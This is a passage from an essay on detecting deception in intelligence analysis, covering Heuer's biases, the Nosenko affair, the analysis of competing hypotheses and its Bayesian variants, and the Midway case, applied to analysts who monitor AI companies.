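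The same bias works against a deceiver who needs to change the target's mind. Heuer advises such a deceiver to begin with strong evidence that forces the target to take the new idea seriously, and to follow it quickly with more. If minor hints came first, the target would ignore or forget them because they would not fit his beliefs. An analyst monitoring AI might therefore look more closely at a sensational leak that is followed within days by several smaller confirmations. But genuine scoops look much the same once other reporters start pursuing them, so the pattern is weak evidence of deception.

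Anchoring is the habit of starting from an initial estimate and adjusting it too little. If early reports put a company's stock of AI chips at 10,000, and later evidence taken alone would suggest 50,000, an anchored analyst may settle on 20,000. Anchoring helps a deceiver who wants the target to keep its current view, and it gives a company a reason to be the first to publish a number. Warnings do not seem to cure the bias. Heuer reports an experiment in which participants saw how anchoring had affected their answers and were urged to overcome it, but showed it again on new questions. He suggested setting aside all earlier estimates and starting from scratch, though he knew of no experiment showing that this works. He also suggested formal calculation, in which the strength of the new evidence determines how far the estimate moves.

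People are also more confident in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body that contains some contradictions. Three heads in a row are consistent but are weak evidence about whether a coin is fair. A deceiver may therefore need only a few matching reports, provided that he controls the channels that might contradict them. A related error is to treat evidence as either true or worthless. An analyst who thinks a report is 80% likely to be accurate tends to accept it and then reason as though it were certain. If a conclusion depends on four such reports, each independent of the others, the chance that all four are accurate is only 41% (0.8⁴).

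Missing evidence is easy to overlook. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues gave some participants a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system could fail, with parts left out. Even experts failed to notice how much was missing, and their judgments suffered. A deceiver is therefore usually safer leaving something out than faking it badly. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they would expect to see if the suspected activity were under way, how likely they would be to see it, and what follows if they do not.

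Suppose a company training a very large model would advertise for networking engineers 70% of the time, and a similar company not training one would do so 20% of the time. If no adverts appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.4, so the analyst should cut her odds of a training run by more than half. If the company hires through private agencies and would rarely advertise anyway, the absence of adverts is almost no evidence against a training run.

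Heuer notes that impressions persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. In a 1975 experiment, Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told them at random that they were doing well or badly. The researchers then admitted that the feedback was fake. Participants still believed they were good or bad at the task, and observers still believed it of them, perhaps because they had already thought of explanations for the supposed success or failure that still seemed plausible. A false report can therefore go on influencing an agency after it learns that an enemy planted it. An officer warned that his agent is under hostile control may decide that the agent's earlier reports were true anyway, or that the warning is a lie.

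### Biases that produce false alarms

Heuer thought analysts could be too suspicious as well as too trusting. Successful deceptions make good stories, so people remember them easily and think they are more common than they are. Similarly, he expected watch office staff, who check incoming reports for signs of events such as an attack, to tend to overestimate the probability of an event because they have trained for it and imagined it many times. An institute that exists to find secret AI projects is prone to the same error.

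Deception is also an unusually satisfying explanation because a hidden plan makes sense of the confusing facts left by blunders, misunderstood orders and compromises between departments. Colleagues often see discovering a deception as a sign of penetrating analysis, though Heuer thought this view was more common among officers who run spies than among analysts.

Another error is to explain other people's behaviour by their character and our own by our circumstances. CIA specialists on the Soviet Union tended to attribute China's behaviour to the character of the Chinese and Moscow's to the pressures on it, while the China specialists did the reverse. Each group knew more about the pressures on the government it studied. An analyst who knows a foreign laboratory only from its papers may read a delayed release as cunning, although she would blame a software bug for the same delay at a company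 where her friends work. If she already thinks the laboratory is devious, deception will seem the natural explanation.

Once someone adopts a deception hypothesis, it becomes almost immune to disproof, because nearly any evidence can be explained as part of the plan. Probability theory shows what is wrong with reasoning in this way. Let D be deception and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, such as an independent source confirming what a suspect said. An analyst's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold afterwards:

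P(D) = P(E) × P(D | E) + P(not E) × P(D | not E)

Suppose an analyst thinks deception is 50% likely and sees a 60% chance that a source's story will be confirmed. If confirmation would raise her estimate of deception to 70%, perhaps because the story would seem too well prepared, then a lack of confirmation must lower it to 20%. She cannot count both outcomes as signs of deception. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would make her less suspicious. If she can't think of any, no evidence will change her mind.

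Heuer thought that an opposite tendency, to dismiss the possibility of deception, might often outweigh these biases. Taking that possibility seriously undermines whatever evidence an analyst has, and officials who need an answer may refuse to consider it.

### The remedies Heuer doubted and those he proposed

American agencies had mostly responded to the problem by collecting more intelligence. Heuer agreed that new technical systems answered narrow questions better, but thought they had contributed little to estimates of intentions or strategy. Experiments suggested that extra information generally makes people more confident without making them more accurate, because they interpret it to fit what they already believe. His argument is weaker for open-source monitors, who often start with very little. A researcher who has only a company's own statements would gain a lot from a record of its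 electricity use, which is more diagnostic than another statement.

Heuer also doubted that greater alertness would protect analysts from deception. A magician's audience is alert, and the magician uses this to direct its attention. An analyst who becomes suspicious of all her evidence has to rely more on her preconceptions. If the deceiver is playing on those preconceptions, she will tend to reject the true evidence as fake, because it does not fit them.

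Heuer thought Ben-Zvi's rule of giving more weight to specific warning signs would raise more false alarms. He also objected that long-held assumptions usually rest on a large body of evidence, and he saw no way to know in advance whether to abandon one in a particular case.

Because people are poor at thinking of all the possible explanations, Heuer wanted analysts to list a full set of hypotheses, write down the observable signs of each, and ask how well each item of evidence distinguishes between them. He later turned this into ACH. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of a later book, he advised that the list should often include deception. To help analysts see familiar material differently, he recommended competing teams, brainstorming across disciplines and a devil's advocate for the deception scenario.

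Heuer proposed a counterdeception staff for questions too large for one person. His example was the dispute over whether Moscow had misled Washington about its missiles during the arms control talks, in which a single analyst could hardly make the best case for both sides. He did not want the staff to become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate. He offered these ideas as suggestions and had no evidence that they would reduce error, but he was encouraged by the way counterintelligence staffs worked alongside the units that ran spies. Yet the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff had been at the centre of the Nosenko affair, which Heuer cited as an example of a deception hypothesis that was almost impossible to disprove.

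### The accusation against Nosenko

*The Monster Plot* (CIA, 1976) reports that a Soviet official named Yuri Nosenko approached an American diplomat in Geneva on 5 June 1962. He soon met CIA officers, including Tennent Bagley, and told them he worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service. He went home, returned to Geneva in early 1964 and defected. He said he had reviewed the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, who had once lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald.

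Some CIA officers already held a theory that Nosenko fitted. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961, told them that the KGB was running an enormous disinformation programme against the West and had recruited a mole inside the CIA. James Angleton, head of the Counterintelligence Staff, was inclined to believe him. Those who accepted the theory thought the KGB had sent Nosenko to draw attention away from the mole. Opponents of the theory called it the Monster Plot.

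In April 1964 the CIA confined Nosenko, and over the next three years its officers interrogated him as a suspected plant. He did not confess. Bagley, by then in charge of counterintelligence in the division that handled Soviet cases, set out the case against him in a report that listed hundreds of discrepancies in what Nosenko had said about his life, his career and the KGB. The report was 835 pages long by Heuer's count and 885 according to The Washington Times (2007), which adds that CIA officers knew it as "The Thousand Pager".

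A new division head, who had not previously specialised in Soviet matters, then asked officers he considered more neutral for a fresh review. They narrowed the discrepancies to 14 and split two to one in Nosenko's favour. The CIA's Office of Security also cleared him in 1968, and the agency later employed him as a consultant. In 1976 it commissioned another investigation, led by John Hart, which produced *The Monster Plot*. Hart's team sided with Nosenko and harshly criticised the CIA's conduct.

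Several of Heuer's biases appear in Hart's account. Bagley and David Murphy, who headed the Soviet division for most of the affair, had both served in the division that covered Eastern Europe. The case of Heinz Felfe, a Soviet agent who rose to be deputy chief of Soviet counterintelligence in the West German intelligence service, had deeply influenced officers there. They believed that the KGB had let Felfe expose some of its real operations in Germany to build his reputation, and Hart's team thought the belief had some substance. If the KGB had sacrificed real operations for Felfe, it might do so again for Nosenko. The precedent was relevant, but one vivid case does not establish the base rate of such sacrifices.

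Golitsyn's theory also came first, and much of what followed had to fit it. Early in 1962 the CIA received a diagnosis that he had a paranoid personality. Officers treated this as a difficulty in keeping him talking and did not discount his general theories because of it. The Counterintelligence Staff had no Russian linguist available for either case, so it relied on translations of Nosenko's statements and on conversations with Golitsyn in his imperfect English. It also shared its conclusions freely but kept most of the evidence to itself. Angleton told people outside the agency that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer then supplying intelligence of great strategic value, was a Soviet provocation. The Soviets executed Penkovsky in 1963.

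Hart's team acknowledged that they were insiders too. All were current or former employees of the directorate that had run the case, and they barely covered the FBI's part in it. Their account of the accusers' state of mind is plausible, but it comes from the accusers' opponents.

### Heuer's five criteria

In 1987 Heuer wrote an article for *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's internal journal, called "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment". He identified five criteria by which officers had judged whether Nosenko was genuine, and argued that they needed to be used together. The criteria transfer easily to a suspected company:

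| Criterion | Question about a defector | Question about an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | What would the adversary gain by sending him? | What would the company gain if outsiders believed this? |
| Anomalies and inconsistencies | Does his story contradict itself or known facts? | Do its papers, adverts and trade records contradict each other? |
| Litmus test | Does he agree with a source we already trust? | Does its claim agree with a measurement we already trust? |
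| Cost accounting | What has the adversary given up by letting him talk? | What would it cost to stage this evidence? |
| Predictive test | If he is a fake, what should happen next? | If the claim is false, what should happen next? |

Motive helps an analyst decide where to look for deception, which is unlikely where nobody stands to gain. But analysts can easily imagine a motive for almost anyone. The KGB's supposed motive for sending Nosenko was to protect a mole whose existence nobody had established. His information about Oswald suggested another, because Moscow badly wanted Washington to believe that it had not killed Kennedy. If Moscow was in fact innocent, an honest defector would have said the same thing as a fake one, so Nosenko's account of Oswald did little to show which he was.

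The case against Nosenko rested mainly on anomalies, some of them serious. He had claimed a higher rank than he held. He had also told the Americans that he had to defect at once because a telegram had recalled him to Moscow, and later admitted that there was no telegram. Other discrepancies were much weaker. A CIA report published by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, contrasts his vague answers about Soviet leaders with his 1962 boast that he circulated among ministers. His father had been a minister, so Nosenko could easily have met such people without learning anything of substance from them.

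The great strength of this criterion is that it produces specific claims that someone can check, but it lacks a comparison. If an interrogator takes 5,000 statements from an honest man and 5% of them prove to be mistaken, mistranslated or inconsistent, she will have 250 discrepancies. To know what hundreds of discrepancies meant, the CIA would have had to question a defector it knew to be genuine as hard and for as long as it questioned Nosenko, under the same conditions.

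Some material in the files may have added bulk without helping analysts tell whether Nosenko was a genuine defector or a plant. According to another document from The Black Vault, officers gave the CIA's handwriting analysts three pages of his pencilled notes in March 1964 and reported the result among the specialists' assessments of him. Unless genuine defectors and plants write differently, such a test has a likelihood ratio of 1.

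Discrepancies are also rarely independent, since one lie about a job produces contradictions about dates, colleagues and offices. Suppose that each of the 14 was twice as likely from a plant as from a genuine defector. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds of deception by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, but if they fell into three groups, each with a single cause, the multiplier would be only 8. This makes the reviewers' split less surprising, because the same list supports very different conclusions depending on how many separate facts produced it.

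In a litmus test, the analyst compares the suspect with a source already judged reliable. This can settle a case quickly if the source is sound. Angleton used Golitsyn as the standard, so Nosenko failed wherever the two disagreed. Nosenko's defenders relied on later Soviet sources, who described his defection as a real loss to the KGB. Believers in the Monster Plot could reply that the KGB had planted those sources as well, so the dispute spread to them.

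Cost accounting looks at what the adversary has lost. Nosenko told the Americans about microphones in their Moscow embassy and gave leads to Soviet spies, including an American sergeant. His accusers replied that Golitsyn had already compromised some of these operations and that others were no longer useful to Moscow. They also claimed in March 1964 that his positive intelligence, meaning information about Soviet policy and politics rather than spying, was practically nil. A later memorandum, also from The Black Vault, calls this incorrect and notes that none of the three people in the CIA's clandestine service who were qualified to judge had been consulted. The criterion is powerful because it is usually hard to give away something valuable without losing by it. But the Felfe case suggests that the KGB would sometimes accept large losses, and an outsider can only guess what a secret was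 worth to its owner.

The CIA review's chapter on the effects of the Monster Plot describes officers treating information that confirmed Nosenko's leads as a reason to distrust those leads. The same group had complained that he supplied too little intelligence. Each objection could be reasonable on its own, because a plant might bring good leads about spies and nothing about policy. But an analyst who would have been suspicious whether or not the leads checked out was making the error in the probability calculation above.

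With the predictive test, the analyst works out what each hypothesis implies and waits to see whether it happens. If the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect a mole, there had to be a mole in the CIA by January 1964. The journalist Jefferson Morley, who interviewed Bagley and read his book, still thinks Nosenko was a true defector because nobody has found a plausible suspect or matching damage to the CIA's operations. Aldrich Ames, the CIA's most notorious mole, began spying only in 1985. This test guards best against hindsight because the analyst commits to a prediction before she knows the outcome. However, it is slow, and believers can protect their theory by making the prediction vaguer, for example by claiming only that there was a mole somewhere at some time, which would almost certainly come true.

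Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine. Career concerns were part of his motive, since *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute in the CIA's journal, recalls that in 1975 he feared his position in the affair would prevent further promotion in operations. The Washington Times nevertheless considers his article the best rebuttal of Bagley on the record, apart from a book by Hart.

### Bagley's reply

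Bagley never accepted the verdict. He set out his argument in *Spy Wars* (Bagley, 2007), after the end of the Soviet Union had allowed him to talk to KGB veterans. He had known Nosenko since the first meetings in Geneva and knew the details of the case better than most of the people who later cleared Nosenko.

His main argument was that the worst discrepancies concerned the centre of Nosenko's story. Nosenko said he had helped run the KGB section that worked against the American embassy in Moscow, but he did not know things that anyone in that job would have dealt with every day. Drink, nerves and a poor memory could explain a wrong date, but hardly ignorance of his own work. Suspicious officers also noticed that a Soviet FBI source in New York had confirmed the telegram that never existed. If two sources tell the same falsehood, they probably got it from the same place, and the KGB was an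 obvious candidate. The source may simply have been repeating office gossip, but a monitor who found the same false figure in two supposedly independent documents would be right to worry.

Bagley also drew on the long history of Soviet deception, which certainly included false agents. The Washington Times thought this part of the book alone was worth the price. The history supports a somewhat higher base rate for deception, but like Bruce's list of failures, it largely leaves out the honest cases.

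The veterans' testimony is harder to assess. *Spy Wars* includes an appendix on the view of Nosenko held by one KGB veteran, who might well have known the truth. He might also have been repeating rumours, protecting former colleagues or telling an old opponent what he wanted to hear. Other Soviet sources had said the opposite, so anyone who uses the veteran's view to judge Nosenko has to explain why the veteran deserves more trust than they do.

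Another appendix is about self-deception, which Bagley called the bane of counterintelligence. He meant that the CIA had preferred a comfortable answer. It did have reasons to want one, since it had treated Nosenko brutally and then hired him, and it would not have welcomed the idea of a mole. Heuer's psychology cannot settle the dispute because each side can use it to explain the other's mistake, and the fact that Bagley held his belief for forty years is little evidence that it was true or false.

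On balance, Nosenko was probably genuine. No one has found the mole central to the theory that the KGB sent him, and his leads did the KGB some harm. The strongest discrepancies Bagley identified remain, but they may have an explanation other than KGB deception.

### What a list of discrepancies could prove

Bagley and his opponents often argued as though Nosenko was either an honest defector or a KGB plant. There was a third possibility, that he was a genuine defector who had inflated his career to make the Americans want him. This would be deception by Nosenko, but not by the KGB, which Stech and Elsässer's distinction between local and global deception captures. The invented figures below show how much the omission matters. They assume that a boaster and a plant would be equally likely to produce a long list of discrepancies:

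| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a long list | Probability after | Probability after, if the analyst ignores the boaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and truthful | 60% | 5% | 9% | 27% |
| Genuine but boastful | 30% | 80% | 69% | not considered |
| Sent by the KGB | 10% | 80% | 23% | 73% |

The discrepancies almost rule out a truthful Nosenko. They raise the probability that he was a plant from 10% to 23%, but an analyst who had never considered that he might be a genuine defector who boasted would put it at 73%. More contradictions of the same sort would not help her tell a boaster from a plant. Evidence that his disclosures harmed the Soviets, and successful predictions, might help.

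Whaley's theory implies that a fake will contain incongruities, and nothing in the Nosenko case contradicts this. But Nosenko, who was probably a genuine defector, also produced hundreds of them. Analysts cannot tell from a search for incongruities alone when a long list is normal, so they also need Heuer's other criteria.

Analysts who monitor AI will encounter many companies that exaggerate. A start-up that inflates its test scores to attract investors will leave contradictions between its papers, its website and its customers' experience, and so will a company that is hiding a military project. An analyst who spends a year on one suspected laboratory will also find mistranslations, wrong dates and careless figures that a less thorough study would miss. To interpret these errors and contradictions, she should spend similar effort on a few laboratories whose activities she can verify, record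 what she finds, and group the contradictions by likely cause before counting them.

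## The Battle of Midway and the analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer at first found Bagley's long report against Nosenko convincing, but then found the defence of Nosenko by Bruce Solie, of the CIA's Office of Security, more convincing. Both men had plenty of evidence, yet they could not both be right. According to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, an obituary that includes James Bruce's recollections, Heuer decided that each had argued like a lawyer and picked the evidence that suited his case. He wanted a procedure that would make analysts compare all the explanations with all the evidence, and this eventually led to ACH.

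### Where ACH came from

Heuer most likely had the idea for ACH by 1981 and turned it into a procedure he could teach at around the time of the CIA's deception course. Officials proposed the course at a conference in 1984, and Bruce dates the first one to 1985, but Heuer had already recommended the central idea in his 1981 article. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally's *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* places the origin in the mid- to late 1970s. In a later talk, however, Heuer said he had developed the tool more than twenty years earlier "for the analysis of deception".

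Bruce credits ACH with exposing the staged fire at Rabta. In the obituary he dates this to shortly after the first course, but in his 2020 article he dates it to March 1990, about five years after the course. He helped to run the course, and he does not describe which hypotheses the analyst listed or how they scored. The analyst may have needed the matrix to solve the case, or looking at the evidence again with deception in mind may have been enough.

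### The eight steps

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they find likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. They don't notice that the same evidence may support other answers equally well. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, in the 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, sets out eight steps to prevent this:

1. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. She drops a hypothesis only if evidence counts against it, and keeps any that merely lack support. Heuer's example of one to keep is deception, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence of it in plain view.
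2. She lists the significant evidence. This includes her own assumptions, and anything she would expect to see under one of the hypotheses but has not seen.
3. She draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working along one row at a time, she marks whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant.
4. She rewords or merges hypotheses where necessary and removes evidence that does not help to separate them, keeping a record of what she removed.
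5. She works down each column and tries to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the likeliest.
6. She identifies the few items that decide the result and asks what would follow if they were wrong. If deception is possible, she asks whether the other side knew about the source and could have manipulated it.
7. She reports how likely all the hypotheses are, including those she rejected.
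8. She names future events that would change her mind.

Heuer illustrated the matrix with a question analysts faced in 1993, whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters. He invented the evidence for the example. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the matter had no diagnostic value, because he might say one thing and do another, which made the statement consistent with every hypothesis. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad were diagnostic, because Iraq would be more likely to send them if it was planning an attack. A company's denial that it does military work lacks diagnostic value for the same reason as Saddam's statement, since the company would probably issue it whether or not it was true.

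Heuer also argued that ACH would have helped in 1998, when India tested nuclear weapons after American agencies had reported no sign of an imminent test. An analyst using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations, and then asked whether she could expect to see them. That is a good question for anyone about to write that there is no evidence of something. But Heuer knew that India had tested. An analyst could have listed the same hypothesis in every earlier year without a test, and ACH would have helped only if something in 1998 had made the hypothesis look more likely than before.

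### Why inconsistencies count for more than support

Heuer counts inconsistencies because almost any reasonable hypothesis will have a long list of evidence consistent with it. Probabilities make this argument more exact. Suppose an analyst marks an item as consistent with a hypothesis whenever she would have at least a 50% chance of seeing it if the hypothesis were true. If an item is consistent with two hypotheses, its likelihood ratio between them cannot exceed 2, because no probability is above 100%. The ratio for an inconsistent item has no such limit. An item that she would see once in a thousand cases under one hypothesis, and half the time under another, has a likelihood ratio of 500.

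By the same reasoning, simply counting inconsistencies is flawed because an item that would appear 40% of the time if the hypothesis were true counts as much as one that would appear 0.1% of the time, although the first is almost no evidence against the hypothesis. Heuer was aware of this. He called the count a rough ranking and told analysts to reconsider any conclusion that did not match their own judgment.

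Counting inconsistencies also favours vague hypotheses, because they predict little and so are hard to contradict. "The company is deceiving us somehow" would be inconsistent with almost nothing. An analyst who adds deception to her list should therefore say what the deceiver is hiding and what he is showing instead. "The company is training large models at this site and calling it an ordinary cloud centre" gives her specific things to look for, such as a certain electricity use, certain equipment and a lack of ordinary customers.

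Pope and colleagues object to the fourth step, in which the analyst discards weak evidence. Suppose one strong item favours hypothesis B over A by 4 to 1, while four independent weak items each favour A by 1.5 to 1. Together the weak items favour A by about 5 to 1, so the combined evidence slightly favours A. An analyst who discarded the weak items would be fairly confident of B. A deceiver will usually fake or hide the strong items first, because he expects them to matter, and he may not be able to control all the weak ones. It is therefore safer to remove only items with a likelihood ratio of 1.

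### How often the evidence would appear anyway

Stech and Elsässer went further and argued that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. In their view, an analyst who follows Heuer judges how likely each hypothesis is given an item of evidence, but never has to ask how often that item would appear if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can exploit this by producing evidence that usually accompanies an activity but can also appear without it.

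Imagine a Japanese intelligence officer in May 1942 who intercepts radio messages that seem to come from American aircraft carriers in the South Pacific. If the carriers are there, he has perhaps a 90% chance of intercepting such messages, so he marks them as consistent with that hypothesis. If the carriers are somewhere else and nobody is faking their messages, the chance might be 5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18. But if the Americans know that he is listening and want to hide where their carriers are, the chance might be 60%. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and the messages are almost worthless as evidence. (All these figures are invented.)

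The objection is only partly fair to Heuer. His chapter suggests that an analyst can replace the pluses and minuses with numbers by asking how probable the item would be if each hypothesis were true. If she fills a whole row in this way, and the list of hypotheses is complete, she can calculate the figure that Stech and Elsässer want. With three hypotheses, A, B and C:

P(E | not A) = [P(B) × P(E | B) + P(C) × P(E | C)] / [P(B) + P(C)]

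Most analysts use pluses and minuses, which cannot go into this formula. If the list of hypotheses omits an explanation, such as fake radio messages, the calculation omits it too. The formula also requires P(B) and P(C), the probabilities of the hypotheses before the evidence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on scientific questions, report a related criticism, that ACH ignores how plausible each hypothesis was at the start.

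Stech and Elsässer called their revised version ACH-CD. The analyst has to include hypotheses in which the adversary hides or fakes something. For each item of evidence and each hypothesis, she estimates how likely the item is if the hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Their software adds a hypothesis called "Other" so that the list is always complete. They admit that collecting the estimates takes the most time. Eighteen items and four hypotheses require 144 estimates, but half are redundant because the formula can calculate them from the other half and the starting probabilities. The analyst could still estimate them to check her own consistency, though she would probably prefer to skip them.

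The software then calculates the likelihood ratio of each possible observation and sorts the observations into three groups: those a deceiver would have to hide, those he might fake, and those that make no difference. Some of the most diagnostic entries are things the analyst does not observe. In *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, McNaught (2011) similarly found that models of deception performed better when they included negative evidence as well as positive observations.

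### Local and global deception in a network

Stech and Elsässer combine the estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements with arrows from each statement to those whose probability it affects. When an analyst enters what she has observed, the software updates the other probabilities. In their network, arrows run from hypotheses to events and from events to evidence. For example, an American plan to ambush the Japanese makes it more likely that the carriers have moved north, which makes it less likely that Japanese aircraft will sight them in the south.

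The layer of events lets an analyst model the difference between local and global deception. A local problem, such as a broken sensor, affects only the link between one event and one report, while a global deception starts from the hypothesis and changes many reports at once. Take three separate radio intercepts that place the carriers in the south, each with an 80% chance of appearing if the carriers are really there. If the carriers are elsewhere, let each intercept have a 10% chance of appearing by mistake. These invented figures give very different results depending on whether the analyst allows for a coordinated plan:

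| Assumption about false intercepts | Chance of all three if carriers are there | Chance of all three if they are elsewhere | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only separate local mistakes | 51% | 0.1% | 512 |
| Also a 20% chance of a coordinated radio deception, which would produce all three 90% of the time | 51% | 18% | 2.8 |

Under the first assumption, each further intercept makes the analyst much more confident. Under the second, a fourth intercept adds very little, because whoever faked three could fake another.

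Stech and Elsässer expect a global deception to be consistent. This consistency helps analysts distinguish a coordinated plan from a run of bad luck, but not from the truth, because true reports are also consistent. To distinguish deception from truth, analysts need a channel that the adversary does not control. Stech and Elsässer acknowledge that the method relies on analysts knowing from experience what normal evidence looks like, as does Whaley's search for incongruities.

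A network is also harder to use than a matrix. *BARD* (2020), which describes a method for building networks in groups, notes that existing tools require considerable training and give little guidance on building the model. A small institute that follows AI companies could manage a matrix in a spreadsheet, but it might need outside help with a network.

### What the Japanese navy knew before Midway

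In the spring of 1942 Admiral Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to invade Midway, an American atoll in the central Pacific, and destroy the US carriers when they came to retake it. American codebreakers were reading enough Japanese radio traffic to follow the preparations. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, they identified Midway as a target on 19 May and later predicted that the attack would come on 4 June. To confirm that the code name "AF" meant Midway, the garrison radioed a false, uncoded report of trouble with its water supply. According to the NSA, the idea came from a conversation between the codebreakers Joseph Rochefort and Jasper Holmes. Japanese listeners then reported that AF was short of water.

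Stech and Elsässer add that the Americans used fake radio traffic to convince the Japanese that their carriers were still in the southwest Pacific. The carriers were waiting near Midway. On 4 June their dive bombers fatally damaged three Japanese carriers within minutes and a fourth later that day.

The Japanese had considered this danger. During war games at the start of May, an officer raised the possibility that American carriers might appear on the flank of the Japanese force while it was attacking Midway, but the umpire blocked any effective planning for it. Stech and Elsässer found that Japanese planners discussed three hypotheses about the American response, one at a time, and never compared them with all the evidence together:

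- **Counter-attack:** the Americans would be surprised, and would send their carriers to retake Midway. The Japanese plan assumed this.
- **No response:** the Americans would be surprised, and would let Japan keep the island.
- **Ambush:** the Americans would not be surprised, and their carriers would be waiting.

Stech and Elsässer scored 18 items of evidence against these hypotheses, first using plain ACH and then using ACH-CD. In the table, Y means the item supports the hypothesis, N means it counts against it, and ? means its effect is uncertain.

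| Evidence (1942) | ACH: counter-attack | ACH: no response | ACH: ambush | ACH-CD: counter-attack | ACH-CD: no response | ACH-CD: ambush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carriers raid Japanese-held islands, Jan–Mar | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y |
| US carriers surprise a Japanese landing force, 10 Mar | N | N | Y | N | N | Y |
| British forces surprise Japan's carriers in the Indian Ocean, 5–9 Apr | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y |
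| Radio traffic gives warning of an air raid on Japan, 18 Apr | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N |
| US units occupy French Frigate Shoals, 31 May–3 June | N | ? | Y | N | Y | Y |
| Intercepts reveal a US carrier force in the Coral Sea, 7–9 May | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N |
| Naval staff assumes two US carriers are left, 7–9 May | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N |
| Aircraft sight both carriers near the Solomon Islands, 15–16 May | Y | ? | N | Y | Y | N |
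| Intercepts place both carriers in the South Pacific, May–3 June | Y | ? | N | Y | Y | N |
| Midway reports a water shortage, 18–20 May | Y | N | ? | Y | Y | ? |
| US forces destroy all long-range aircraft sent to scout Midway, May | N | ? | Y | N | N | Y |
| Fleet estimate puts two US carriers near Australia or Hawaii, 24 May | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N |
| Japanese intelligence on the Aleutians is out of date, 24 May | Y | Y | Y | ? | ? | ? |
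| Signs of US readiness near Midway and Hawaii, 29–31 May | N | N | Y | N | N | Y |
| Naval staff suspects the Americans know the plan, 2 June | N | N | Y | N | N | Y |
| Carrier force expects no US carriers nearby, 3 June | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N |
| US patrol plane finds the invasion force, 3 June | N | ? | Y | N | N | Y |
| Scout plane reports US carriers within 150 miles, 4 June | N | N | Y | N | N | Y |
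| **Total N** | **9** | **6** | **7** | **9** | **8** | **7** |

Japanese submarines were supposed to refuel seaplanes at French Frigate Shoals, a reef between Midway and Hawaii, on their way to scout Pearl Harbor. American units had occupied the reef, so the flight never took place, and the Japanese lost a chance to find out whether the carriers were in port.

### Testing the matrix

Heuer's rule favors the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. Applied to the plain ACH table, it gives the wrong answer, that the Americans would be surprised and do nothing. Stech and Elsässer compared the evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of applying the rule strictly, and concluded that an ambush was about as likely as the counter-attack that Yamamoto expected.

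The "no response" hypothesis comes out ahead partly because it has five question marks. Of the items that do bear on it, 6 of 13 (46%) count against it, compared with 7 of 17 (41%) for an ambush. Its lead shows how the count can favor a hypothesis because less of the evidence bears on it.

In the ACH-CD table the ambush has the fewest inconsistencies, but this depends on the last two rows. The final row records a Japanese scout plane finding the American carriers on the morning of the battle, about two hours before the dive bombers struck. By then an analyst no longer needed a matrix to tell him that they were there. The row before it is more reasonable evidence, because a commander who learned on 3 June that the Americans had found his invasion force could still have turned back. The results with different sets of rows are:

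| Rows included | ACH: counter-attack / no response / ambush | ACH-CD: counter-attack / no response / ambush |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 9 / 6 / 7 | 9 / 8 / 7 |
| Without the last two | 7 / 5 / 7 | 7 / 6 / 7 |
| Also without the warning of 2 June, which never reached the carriers | 6 / 4 / 7 | 6 / 5 / 7 |
| Without the last two or the five rows about what the Japanese believed | 6 / 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 / 4 |

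The bottom row leaves out Japanese assumptions and estimates because they are conclusions drawn from other evidence, and including them would count that evidence twice. Without them, ACH-CD slightly favours an ambush and plain ACH produces a tie. An analyst could defend several of these choices in advance, and they lead to different answers, so the count alone was not a reliable guide.

Some individual scores are also doubtful. Both tables count the sighting of the carriers near the Solomon Islands in mid-May as evidence against an ambush. But the Solomons are about 2,600 nautical miles from Midway, little more than a week's voyage at 15 knots, and the battle was almost three weeks away. Stech and Elsässer also scored the later radio intercepts as evidence against an ambush, even in ACH-CD. If the Americans were planning an ambush and knew that the Japanese were listening, they had good reason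 to fake such messages. Counting the intercepts as neutral and leaving out the last two rows would give the ambush hypothesis six inconsistencies, the same number as "no response".

Pope and colleagues developed another version of ACH in which the analyst also records how uncertain each judgment is. Their software then measures how much the items that bear on a hypothesis disagree, and they regard strong disagreement as a possible sign of deception or of a mistaken model. The ambush column, with nine items for and seven against in ACH-CD, would probably have triggered a warning. But evidence often conflicts even when nobody is deceiving anyone, so the warning would have been a reason to collect more evidence.

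### How 9% became 98%

Stech and Elsässer's network gives a far more dramatic result than either table. They began with what they called notional probabilities and then entered the evidence month by month:

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | April 1942 | May 1942 | 3 June 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-attack | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| No response | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
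| Other | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

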